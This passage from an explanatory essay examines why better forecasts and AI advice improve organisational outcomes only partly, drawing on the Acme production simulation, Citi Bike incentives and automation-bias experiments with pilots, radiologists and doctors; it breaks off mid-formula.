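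Gans's conclusion can reverse when people find probabilities hard to use. A busy technician may prefer an instruction to take the pump to a probability. He shows that building in the costs is better when the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) makes the related point that users spend less mental effort if they ask only for predictions that bear on their decision.

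### When attention is costly

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) studies how a machine's prediction changes how much attention a person gives to a decision. Its model uses rational inattention, a theory in which people choose how closely to investigate, and each reduction in their uncertainty takes effort. In the model, the machine's information is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and using it takes no effort.

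Suppose a purchasing clerk decides whether to accept new suppliers, of whom 15% are suitable. The clerk values every correct decision at 1 and every wrong one at nothing. If λ is the price of attention, the model predicts that the clerk will investigate only when the chance that a supplier is suitable lies between these limits:

*lower limit = 1 ÷ (e^(1/λ) + 1)*

*upper limit = e^(1/λ) ÷ (e^(1/λ) + 1)*

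The clerk is confident enough to decide without investigating when a case falls outside the limits. If a case falls between them, the clerk investigates until the chance of being right reaches the upper limit. When investigating takes more effort, the limits move towards 50% and the clerk investigates fewer cases.

A hurried clerk with a λ of 0.72 investigates a supplier only if the chance that it is suitable is between 20% and 80%. Only 15% of suppliers are suitable, so this clerk rejects them all without investigating. The company then installs a machine that checks suppliers' accounts and correctly rules out 70% of applicants. Half of the remaining 30% are suitable, so the clerk now investigates each of them and decides correctly in 80% of those cases. A clerk with more time and a λ of 0.34 has limits of 5% and 95%, and would investigate with or without the machine.

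The formulas in *Human and Machine* give these results for 10,000 applicants, with effort in the same units as correct decisions:

| | Hurried clerk alone | Hurried clerk with machine | Unhurried clerk alone | Unhurried clerk with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 8,500 | 9,400 | 9,500 | 9,850 |
| Unsuitable suppliers accepted | 0 | 300 | 56 | 75 |
| Suitable suppliers rejected | 1,500 | 300 | 444 | 75 |
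| Effort | 0 | 417 | 761 | 504 |

The example reproduces the main results that Boyacı and colleagues prove. The machine always makes the person more accurate overall, but it can increase one type of error, such as accepting unsuitable suppliers. It can also make people work harder, specifically those under the most pressure. The hurried clerk, who used to ignore every application, now has 3,000 worth reading, while the unhurried clerk, who used to read them all, can skip most of them. A company that buys the machine to relieve its most overworked staff may therefore give them more work.

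More accurate decisions can still leave the company worse off. With the machine, the hurried clerk wrongly rejects 1,200 fewer suppliers but wrongly accepts 300 more. If accepting a bad supplier costs the company more than four times as much as losing a good one, the extra acceptances cost more than the avoided rejections save. The clerk is locally rational because he or she decides well by a target that counts all errors equally, but in that case the machine has made the effects of local rationality worse. A clerk who worked from the company's real costs would demand stronger evidence before accepting a supplier.

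These results come from a theoretical model, so they don't show how real clerks behave. The person in the model knows exactly how reliable the machine is and gives its output the right weight. That assumption guarantees the improvement in accuracy and rules out automation bias.

### Dividing the decision

The clerk and the machine do different jobs, one after the other. The organisation theorist Phanish Puranam, writing in Quality Digest, points out that this is only one of at least four ways to divide a decision. People and machines can do different tasks or the same one, and can work in sequence or in parallel. For the supplier decision, the four arrangements might look like this:

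| | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| **Different tasks** | The machine checks the accounts, then the clerk inspects the suppliers that pass. | The machine rates finances while the clerk rates product quality, and the company combines the ratings. |
| **Same task** | The machine recommends a decision, then the clerk reconsiders the whole case. | The machine and the clerk each judge the whole case, and the company averages their scores. |

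Puranam recommends specialisation when people or machines are clearly better at part of the work. He would leave sales calls to people and have algorithms compare companies' financial figures. But as in any division of labour, one party can screen out cases that the other would have judged better. If the machine filters suppliers by their accounts, a new firm with thin accounts and an excellent product never reaches the clerk who could recognise the product's quality.

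Averaging a person's forecast with a machine's can cancel some of their errors. Suppose the shop has a human forecaster and a machine whose errors are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 20. The error of the average forecast then has a standard deviation of about 14, and with the right ordering rule the expected cost falls from 35 to about 25. If their errors are identical, averaging gains nothing. A person who has seen the machine's forecast may drift towards it, which is a reason to collect the person's forecast first.

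The arrangement also affects what people can learn. A clerk who sees only the suppliers that pass the machine's check gets no evidence about those it wrongly rejected. The company could let a few rejected suppliers through as a test, but a manager responsible for this month's purchases has little reason to volunteer.

### Does AI make organisations less rational?

Jemielniak argues that AI often makes organisational decisions less rational even while it improves prediction, speed and consistency. In his view, a rational organisation should not only reach a given target but also notice when its categories no longer fit a case and ask whether the target is worth pursuing.

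He gives four reasons. Organisations replace their real goals with measurable stand-ins, as in the health-cost case. People defer to automated advice. Data leave out the circumstances of individual cases, so an automated system that requires a fixed address might refuse welfare to a homeless person who qualifies for it. Precise answers discourage people from questioning the assumptions behind them. Jemielniak adds that staff may take the blame for bad decisions that they had the authority to overrule but lacked the time or information to challenge.

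Przegalinska, his colleague at Kozminski University in Warsaw, accepts that these problems are real, but argues in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique* that he compares AI with an idealised picture of human judgement. Organisations failed to question their assumptions long before they had AI. She cites Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which bureaucratic routines kept people from seeing that something was going wrong. In her view, the health-cost case is an argument for choosing better targets and checking algorithms for bias, and formal systems can make an organisation's decisions easier to inspect and challenge.

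Przegalinska is right that, to show that AI lowers rationality, Jemielniak would have to compare decisions made with it to those the same organisation would have made without it. A collection of failures shows that harm is possible but not how often it happens. Her conclusion that well-designed systems can support rational organisations is difficult to test, because a defender could blame any failure on bad design.

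Jemielniak also overstates the limits of machines when he says that AI systems cannot ask whether someone has framed a problem correctly. That is true of a program that outputs only a demand forecast, but not of current language models. If someone describes the shop's costs to a language model and asks about the shop's ordering rule, the model can explain why ordering the mean is a mistake.

The worked examples show why neither general position settles the matter. When the shop used the new forecast with the wrong rule, its costs fell from 80 to 40, and the cost of its local rationality, which is the gap between what it paid and what it could have paid, fell from 45 to 22. In the example of the hurried clerk, however, a machine could leave the company worse off than before even if it was never wrong about the suppliers it ruled out.

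Jemielniak's concern about unquestioned assumptions applies even to the shop. Its forecast error and costs have both halved, so its managers have little reason to suspect that they are still paying more than twice what they need to.

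## Why can a much better forecast bring an organisation only part of the possible gain?

A forecast affects a company's sales only through the decisions people base on it, and those decisions often belong to several departments. The shop with the new forecast could have fixed its remaining problem by changing its own ordering rule. In a manufacturer, the problem may lie in an adjacent rule (a decision rule next to the one the company changed), which the forecasting team may not know exists.

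Sankaran, Palomino and colleagues (2022), in *A Modeling Approach for Measuring the Performance of a Human-AI Collaborative Process*, simulated this situation in a fictitious company called Acme. A neural network made Acme's forecasts much more accurate, and lost sales fell by 39%. Changing how Acme managed its production capacity then cut the remaining lost sales by 42%.

### The Acme simulation

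Acme makes a product and fills orders from stock. Customers return some units, which go back into stock. Each month Acme forecasts its sales and returns, and plans to produce the difference.

All the data are synthetic. Sankaran and colleagues took a seasonal series from the M competition, a public contest between forecasting methods, and generated artificial sales with a similar pattern. They then divided Acme's customers into three groups with different habits of returning products, and simulated the returns. This produced 480 months of data, and they kept part of it for testing.

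A simple formula represents the company's old, judgemental forecast. It is a form of anchoring and adjustment, like the ordering rule in the beer game. Each month, the planners move their estimate a third of the way towards the latest sales figure. If they expected to sell 70 units and sold 82, their next estimate is 74. The formula does not account for the seasons, so it reacts to each peak only after the peak has begun.

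The new forecast comes from recurrent neural networks, which process a series in order and carry information forward from earlier months. The network for sales uses the previous 36 months. The one for returns uses recent sales to each customer group, since products have to be sold before anyone can return them.

| | Mean squared error, old forecast | Mean squared error, new forecast | Fall in squared error | Fall in root mean squared error |
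|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 21.4 | 2.7 | 87% | 64% |
| Returns | 5.8 | 1.1 | 81% | 56% |

The last column shows the square root of each error, which converts it back to units of product. A typical error in the sales forecast fell from about 4.6 units to 1.6.

This was the partial-model test, and the new forecast passed it easily. For the whole-model test, Sankaran and colleagues connected the forecast to rules for production, orders and capacity. The production rule is

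*production = the smaller of capacity and (forecast sales − forecast returns)*

New orders join a backlog, and Acme ships as much of the backlog as its stock allows. It aims to deliver within a month. If it can't, some customers give up:

*lost sales = (backlog ÷ shipments − 1) × shipments ÷ 2*

The first part is how many months late delivery will be, and the 2 is the delay in months that customers tolerate. The formula simplifies to (backlog − shipments) ÷ 2, so Acme loses half of the orders it can't fill in a month.

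Acme can normally produce 55 units a month and can stretch to 66. While deliveries are late, its capacity rises each month by half of the remaining distance to 66. When deliveries are on time again, capacity falls back towards 55:

*monthly fall in capacity = (capacity − 55) ÷ ramp-down time*

The ramp-down time was two months at first. With these rules, the new forecast reduced lost sales from 29.06 to 17.85 units and average stock from 39.46 to 37.17 units.

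### How surplus stock hid the capacity problem

Sankaran and colleagues saw in the graphs that capacity rose and fell much more sharply with the new forecast, and that the remaining lost sales came in dense clusters. They suspected that Acme was giving up its extra capacity too soon, so they lengthened the ramp-down time from two months to four and changed nothing else.

| Lost sales (units) | Old forecast | New forecast |
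|---|---|---|
| Two-month ramp-down | 29.06 | 17.85 |
| Four-month ramp-down | 26.10 | 10.27 |

A simplified example shows why the accurate forecast depends more on capacity. Suppose customers' orders, net of returns, alternate between 40 units in quiet months and 64 in busy ones. Acme's old formula would settle into predicting 54.4 for the quiet months and 49.6 for the busy ones. It would be wrong by 14.4 units every month, but the errors would cancel out because Acme would sell each quiet month's surplus in the following busy month. It would never run short or need more than its normal capacity of 55 units a month.

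With a perfect forecast, Acme would make exactly 40 units in the quiet month and have nothing left over. It would then try to make 64 in the busy month, reach its capacity limit at 55 and run short by 9. Acme had not reached this limit before because bad forecasts had left it with surplus stock.

In this example, the perfect forecast does worse than the bad one. The simulated company did better with its new forecast because the surplus from the old one often did not arrive before a peak. But the example contradicts a remark by Sankaran and colleagues that Acme would lose no sales if its forecasts were perfect. The remark holds only if Acme always has the capacity to make what it forecasts.

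The ramp-down time matters when one peak soon follows another. Suppose Acme's capacity has risen to 63 when deliveries return to normal, and two months later Acme needs to make 61 units. With a two-month ramp-down, capacity falls to 59 and then 57, leaving Acme 4 units short. With a four-month ramp-down, it falls to 61 and then 59.5, leaving Acme 1.5 units short. Acme gains less from the extra capacity with the old forecast, which smooths out the peaks and so seldom leads Acme to plan that much production.

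Sankaran and colleagues give a slightly different explanation: the extra capacity lets Acme clear its backlog. Their equations don't allow this, because production can never exceed forecast sales minus forecast returns. Extra capacity helps only when the forecast is above what Acme could otherwise make.

Acme's planners also follow a second weak rule, which ignores both the stock they already have and the orders they have yet to fill. Even the players in the beer game adjusted their orders for their stock. If Acme's planners did the same, they could use idle capacity in quiet months to prepare for busy ones. Sankaran and colleagues did not test this, so Acme could probably do better than the best result in their table.

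### What the two changes are worth together

The four results make it possible to calculate the complementarity between the two changes:

- The new forecast alone saves 29.06 − 17.85 = 11.21 units.
- The slower ramp-down alone saves 29.06 − 26.10 = 2.96 units.
- Both together save 29.06 − 10.27 = 18.79 units.

The savings from each change alone add up to 14.17 units, so the other 4.62 units of the joint saving come from making both changes together. If Acme installs the forecast but keeps its current capacity rule, it gets about 60% of the joint saving.

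The result also holds when the effects are multiplied instead of added. The new forecast alone reduces lost sales to 61% of their original level, and the slower ramp-down alone reduces them to 90%. If these effects were independent, making both changes would reduce lost sales to about 16 units. In the simulation with both changes, lost sales fell to 10.27 units.

The slower ramp-down saves the capacity manager 2.96 units with the old forecast and 7.58 with the new one. A manager who tested it before the new forecast arrived might reasonably have decided that it wasn't worth the trouble. The manager would need to reconsider that decision afterwards, but nothing in the capacity department would have changed to prompt this.

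In harder cases, neither change is worth making alone. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) describes a model of this kind. Suppose a company is considering two changes that cost 2 each. Together they bring in 10 in good conditions and lose 10 in bad ones, and either change by itself only loses money. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, but the company can buy a forecast of which is coming. Its average gain is

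*½ × (V × e − 2c)*

Here V is the joint benefit of 10, c is the cost of each change, and e measures the quality of the forecast, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for a perfect forecast. The ½ appears because the company acts only when the forecast is favourable, which happens half the time. If the formula gives a negative number, the company does not act, so its gain is zero.

A forecast that is right 70% of the time has an e of 0.4, which is just enough to cover the cost of the changes. One that is right 90% of the time brings an average gain of 2, and a perfect one brings 3. These gains don't include the cost of the forecast or of assessing the changes together. But a company that considers only one change at a time gains nothing even from a perfect forecast, so it would see a trial of better forecasting as a failure. Acme's trial looked like a success, although the company missed about 40%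 of the possible saving.

### How strong is the Acme case?

Acme missed part of the possible gain. Its new forecast reduced lost sales and stock before anyone changed the capacity rule, so no one at Acme would have had reason to regret the new forecast.

The gap between the forecast's improvement and the company's is also smaller than it first appears. Forecast error fell by 87% and lost sales by only 39%, but the 87% is a fall in squared error, which exaggerates the benefit of removing large errors. In ordinary units, the error in the sales forecast fell by 64%. Even that figure need not match the fall in lost sales, because Acme doesn't lose sales when the forecast is too high.

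Some of the gain may not require machine learning. The old formula doesn't account for the seasons, and Sankaran and colleagues say that this explains much of the neural network's advantage in forecasting sales. A planner who looked up sales for the same month in the previous year might have closed part of the gap. The study didn't include a seasonal rule of this kind, so it can't separate the benefit of the neural network from that of accounting for the seasons.

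The complementarity figure is also uncertain. It comes from one artificial history, and another might have had more or fewer peaks close together. Sankaran and colleagues also chose the slower ramp-down after seeing where the new forecast lost sales and measured its effect on the same data, which favours the new forecast. A change designed around the old forecast's weaknesses might have saved more than 2.96 units.

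The cost of the slower ramp-down is unclear. Sankaran and colleagues call it nearly cost-neutral because Acme used 57.8 units of capacity a month with the new forecast and 56.1 with the old. But this compares the two forecasts, and the cost of a slower ramp-down depends on comparing the two ramp-down times with the same forecast. The model also doesn't include prices. If keeping extra workers for two more months costs more than the rescued sales are worth, the quick ramp-down was right and Acme's capacity department had no local rationality to correct.

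In the experiment by Sankaran and colleagues, the change that helped was removing capacity more slowly, while the delay in adding capacity stayed at two months. In their discussion, however, they describe the change as a shorter delay in using extra capacity. They also write that machine learning speeds up an organisation and that its other decisions must keep pace, a lesson their experiment doesn't support.

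### Does better accuracy bring better results in real data?

The most direct support for Acme's mechanism comes from a study of a company that supplies spare parts under contract. In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) compared 38 forecasting methods on the company's records. They fed every forecast into the same stocking policy and replayed 20,330 real orders, counting an order as filled only if every part in it was available.

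The more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders. The correlation between the methods' rankings on accuracy and on orders filled was −0.555, where −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reversed the other. Customers ordered most parts only occasionally, and 70% of the monthly demand figures were zero. Some of the least accurate methods kept predicting demand in months when there was none. These errors increased the stock held under the stocking policy, creating a hidden reserve like the one at Acme.

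This doesn't mean that companies should prefer bad forecasts. The measure of service leaves out the burden of extra stock, so any method that predicts too much looks better than it is. A company could get a similar reserve by combining an accurate forecast with a deliberate safety stock, and it would then know how much it was holding. Chin and colleagues showed that correcting the bias of one existing model, without retraining it, raised the share of complete orders from 54% to 63%.

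*Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues, 2026) measured costs using simulated demand for truck parts in 48 scenarios. Two machine-learning methods tied for the smallest average error, at 0.43, but total costs were about 820,000 with one and 750,000 with the other. Croston's method, an older technique for rare demand, had a larger average error of 0.52 but the lowest total costs, at 740,000. Accuracy may have been a poor guide to costs because Fukuhara and colleagues tuned their models to minimise absolute error, which favours predictions near zero for rarely ordered parts.

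For goods that sell more steadily, more accurate forecasts can also lower costs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which used retail food sales, the neural network with the lowest costs cut the cost of shortages and leftovers by 18.7% compared with a naive forecast. The network with the smallest root mean squared error came second on cost, by less than 1%. Accuracy is the least reliable guide to cost when demand is rare and irregular, or when another rule limits what the company can do with the forecast.

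### The Citi Bike study

Acme's creators later applied their method to a real service, Citi Bike, New York's bicycle-sharing system, which Lyft operates. Riders take a bike from one docking station and leave it at another. An empty station can't rent out bikes and a full one can't accept them, so Lyft has to keep moving bikes around. It moves some overnight with its own vehicles. During the day it also offers points to riders, known as Bike Angels, who take bikes from crowded stations or return them to empty ones.

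Sankaran, Palomino and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a System Dynamics Framework for Human-ML Decisions*, found that at one busy station in August 2023, the system often offered the points when there was little need and withheld them when the station was close to running out. The researchers chose the thresholds for "little need" themselves, and this station was among those that offered the most incentives, so the finding may not hold across the city.

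Forecasting is difficult here because part of the demand is hidden, as it was at the shop that sold out of bread at noon. The New York City Comptroller's *Riding Forward* reports that the lack of bikes and docks reduces ridership, especially in the Bronx and upper Manhattan. Sankaran and colleagues tried to recover the missing demand by replacing unusually low and unusually high figures with the average for that station and time of day. This correction is rough because it doesn't check whether a quiet ten minutes was due to an empty station or a lack of customers.

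They then trained neural networks to predict rentals and returns at seven neighbouring stations in ten-minute steps. The networks' mean squared error was 18% to 31% lower than that of simpler methods.

#### A more accurate forecast with twice the outages

Before connecting the forecasts to the incentives, the researchers ran a partial-model test. They used each forecast to project the number of bikes at a station, and planned a delivery or removal whenever the projection showed the station running out of bikes or docks. Then they ran four days of actual demand against that plan and judged the forecast by the number of outages.

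At one station, the plan based on the neural forecast led to 72 outages, compared with 37 for exponential smoothing, a standard method that works much like Acme's old formula. The neural forecast had smaller errors, but it tended to predict too few returns and slightly too many rentals. Both errors lowered the projected number of bikes, which fell further and further below the real number, so the plan delivered bikes to the station when it was already full.

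| Forecast | Squared error, rentals | Squared error, returns | Drift in projected bikes | Outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 1.46 | 1.27 | +59 | 37 |
| Neural network | 1.05 | 1.03 | −77 | 72 |
| Neural network, bias corrected | 1.05 | 1.02 | +12 | about 29 |

The drift, which is the total bias in returns minus the total bias in rentals, explains the outages much better than the squared error does. The network missed 59 returns over four days, or about a tenth of a bike in every ten-minute step. The square of a tenth is a hundredth, so this bias adds almost nothing to the squared error of 1.03. But the missed returns accumulate in a station's stock, and an extra tenth of a bike every ten minutes soon fills the station.

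The researchers retrained the network with a penalty for bias. Its squared error hardly changed, but it now led to 22% fewer outages than exponential smoothing.

This is stronger evidence of harm than Acme provides, because the forecast that scored best on its process metric made the outcome worse. The problem is also easier to solve, because the forecasting team could fix it alone once someone had counted outages, whereas Acme needed a change in another department. The detailed figures cover only one station over four days, although the researchers saw the same problem at several other stations.

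#### Forecasts and incentives together

The whole-model test covered two stations with opposite patterns of demand. In the simulation, the operator combines the forecast with the current number of bikes, gradually updates its view of the risk, and offers points when a station seems likely to run out of bikes or docks. The researchers varied five settings, including how quickly the operator reacts, how far ahead it looks and how often it updates the forecast. They ran the resulting 108 policies on each of four days.

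The incentives reduced outages in 189 of the 432 runs, or 44%. How quickly the operator updated its view of the risk mattered most. Incentives reduced outages in 89 of 144 runs when updating took about 30 minutes, in 81 when it took an hour, and in only 19 when it took two hours.

The settings also depended on one another. On 23 August, when the forecasts were poor, only eight policies did better than offering no incentives. Seven of them looked further ahead, and seven reacted quickly to the actual number of bikes. Looking ahead helped the operator start moving bikes early. But if it was slow to notice that the bikes had arrived, it kept rewarding riders until the station they came from ran short, and then had to move bikes back.

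These results provide little evidence of how well Citi Bike's incentives work in practice. The researchers started both stations with no bikes, because otherwise there were too few outages to compare the policies. When they instead used their forecasts to choose how many bikes each station should have in the morning, this alone prevented most outages. Better overnight stocking might therefore help these two stations more than any refinement of the points system. The data on incentives were also scarce, since public access ended on 25 August 2023.

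Real riders can move bikes just to earn points, which the model leaves out because it assumes that points only redirect people who already want to ride. Schneier (2024), in *Hacking the “Bike Angels” System for Moving Bikeshares*, quotes a news report about seven riders who moved bikes one block, from Broadway to Seventh Avenue, until one station was empty and the other full. They did this within 15 minutes, just before the algorithm updated its rewards, and could then earn points for solving the problem they had created. According to Fox 5 NY's *Lyft cracking down on Citi Bike riders cashing in big*, Lyft wrote to riders in late August 2024 asking them to stop. One of the riders said that they had just been following the algorithm.

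The riders were pursuing their own income, so this is closer to a conflict of interest than to local rationality. But the points system paid out when a full station was next to an empty one, whatever had caused the imbalance, and a better demand forecast would not have fixed that weakness.

### Does mixing people and machines amplify local rationality?

Sankaran's thesis *Towards an Evaluation of the Business Value of AI* (2026), which is based on both cases, concludes that AI models tested in isolation may give disappointing results on the whole task. The bike station with 72 outages supports this. The Acme case supports a milder version, since its results were good but could have been better.

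The papers behind the thesis go further. The Acme study claims that combining machine calculation with limited human judgement "amplifies" the risk of local rationality. *Towards a System Dynamics Framework for Human–Machine Learning Decisions* (Sankaran, Palomino and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the bike study, repeats the claim. Their argument is that because a machine doesn't share an organisation's habits and beliefs, it can lead the organisation into conditions that its other rules have never had to handle. This happened at Acme, where the new forecast required sharper changes in production than the capacity rule could follow.

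Whether Acme's local rationality became worse depends on the comparison. Keeping the quick ramp-down lost Acme 2.96 units of sales with the old forecast and 7.58 with the new one, so the capacity rule became a bigger mistake. But if the new forecast was available from the start, Acme was originally forgoing 18.79 units, and installing the forecast reduced this to 7.58. The first comparison is useful for deciding which rule to examine next, and the second for deciding whether to install the new forecast.

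Neither comparison shows that the mixture of human and machine was responsible, because neither study compares mixed arrangements with fully human and fully automated ones. The Acme simulation uses formulas in place of people. Acme would have lost the same number of sales if a computer had run the same capacity formula, and production would have run into the same limit if a human planner had used a calendar to predict the seasonal peaks.

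In the bike study, however, the benefit of the incentives varied most between settings on 23 August, when forecasts were poor, and least on 24 August, when they were most accurate. Two days of data are weak evidence, but they suggest that accurate forecasts can make an organisation less dependent on getting its other rules exactly right.

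## Why do people accept machine advice that is wrong?

The Acme and Citi Bike simulations used fixed rules to turn a forecast into action. Real people can question a machine's output before they act on it, and many organisations rely on them to do so. In experiments since the 1990s, people have often let a machine's errors through, even with evidence of the error in front of them.

The tendency to accept wrong machine advice is called automation bias, and it takes two forms. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A commission error happens when a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite other evidence. For example, a warehouse clerk whose software warns of low stock makes an omission error by overlooking an empty shelf because no warning appeared. The clerk makes a commission error by reordering a part after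 a false warning, even though the full shelf is in view.

### The flight simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the founding experiment, which compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half also had an aid that announced when a gauge or the map required them to press a button. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

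Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. The aided group got about 11 more events right when the aid was correct, and about six fewer when it failed.

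The students did not overrate the aid either. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a cockpit display showed a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the display alone was not enough evidence to justify it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in highly automated cockpits were also likely to "remember" seeing confirming signs that had not been there.

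### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Students and pilots in a simulator have other things to do besides checking, but wrong advice also affects radiologists reading mammograms, whose main task is to judge the image. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

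| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but how much is uncertain because the most experienced group had only five people. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

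The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones but has no figures for radiologists reading without a machine, so part of each gap may be due to right suggestions helping them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists some reason to trust the later ones.

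### Experiments with language models

A language model can give reasons for a wrong answer, which may make the error harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model. Those exposed to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although they were trained in AI and free to ignore the model.

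A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors in three of six cases. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other models rated its advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Doctors may catch more errors when something directs their attention to them, but the traffic light also gave these doctors a second opinion, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

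In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and people must say how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. Many say 100 minutes, but the answer is five.

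Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when its answer was wrong they followed it 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people working alone, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

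People can also decline to answer a hard question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it.

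In the third experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. With these payments, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants who could consult the AI declined just 2% of the time and got 17% right, compared with 33% for those who couldn't. But their average confidence was 73.5, against 37.7 without AI, and someone who is about 74% sure of an answer should give it on these terms. Most of the damage therefore came from their mistaken beliefs, and deciding to answer was sensible given those beliefs.

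Later experiments reminded participants of the payments before every question, which made them a little more cautious. In the fourth experiment, people with access to AI declined to answer 8% of the time with payments and 2% without. People with the same payments but no AI declined 41% of the time. The pattern was similar in another experiment that displayed the advice automatically.

In all these studies, the researchers chose or planted the errors, so the results show how people respond to wrong advice, not how often they receive it. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a weak model, and found that newer models often answered most of their film questions correctly.

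### When is it sensible not to check?

Accepting some wrong advice can be part of a sensible policy if the machine is usually right and checking takes effort. Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational. In their first experiment, people with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time still averaged about 51% correct, slightly more than those without it.

Suppose an insurance company uses a machine to assess claims, and a reviewer can check each result before the company pays. The machine errs in 2% of cases. A check catches 80% of errors and takes time worth 5. A missed error costs the reviewer 50, in the form of a worse appraisal, and costs the company 1,000. The value of a check is

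*error rate × share of errors caught × cost of a missed error*

The expected benefit of a check is 0.02 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.8 for the reviewer and 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16 for the company. Because a check costs 5, the reviewer does better by skipping it, and the company loses an average of 16 − 5 = 11 per claim.

If a better machine errs in only 0.5% of cases, a check is worth 4 to the company and 0.2 to the reviewer. It still costs 5, so skipping it is now right for both. The totals for 1,000 claims, including the cost of checking, are:

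| Machine's error rate | Reviewer's cost, no checks | Reviewer's cost, all checked | Company's cost, no checks | Company's cost, all checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 5,200 | 20,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 5,050 | 5,000 | 6,000 |

The company gains from checks when the error rate is above 0.625%, but the reviewer gains only when it is above 12.5%. Between those two rates, skipping checks is locally rational. Below 0.625%, skipping checks is the best policy, even though at a rate of 0.5%, for example, five wrong assessments in every 1,000 get through. Anyone who examined only those five might wrongly conclude that the reviewer accepted bad advice because of automation bias.

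If the cost of 5 represents time that the reviewer needs to meet the company's quota of claims, the reviewer who skips a check is pursuing a goal that the company assigned. If it represents the reviewer's preference for leaving early, this is closer to a conflict of interest.

Some evidence is consistent with the idea that people accept wrong advice to save effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. People also overrule wrong advice more often when they have a reason to take care. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which had 450 participants, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants, and followed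 its correct answers slightly more often. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so their separate effects are unknown.

The effort of checking can't explain every case, however. The students in the flight simulator had the correct gauges on the same screen as the aid, and a glance would have exposed a wrong instruction, although the joystick task competed for their attention. The pilots who shut down a working engine broke a rule that they endorsed. Some pilots also remembered evidence that they never saw, but someone who skips a check to save time should at least know that they skipped it. These are mistakes by the person's own standards, so they aren't locally rational.

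### Incentives and overreliance

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that people can rely too much on AI without making any mistake. In their model, a person either accepts the machine's answer or works out their own. A correct answer earns a reward and a wrong one brings a penalty, whoever produced it, but only working it out takes effort. The person knows how likely each answer is to be right, and accepts the machine's if

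*machine's chance of being right ≥ own chance − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)*

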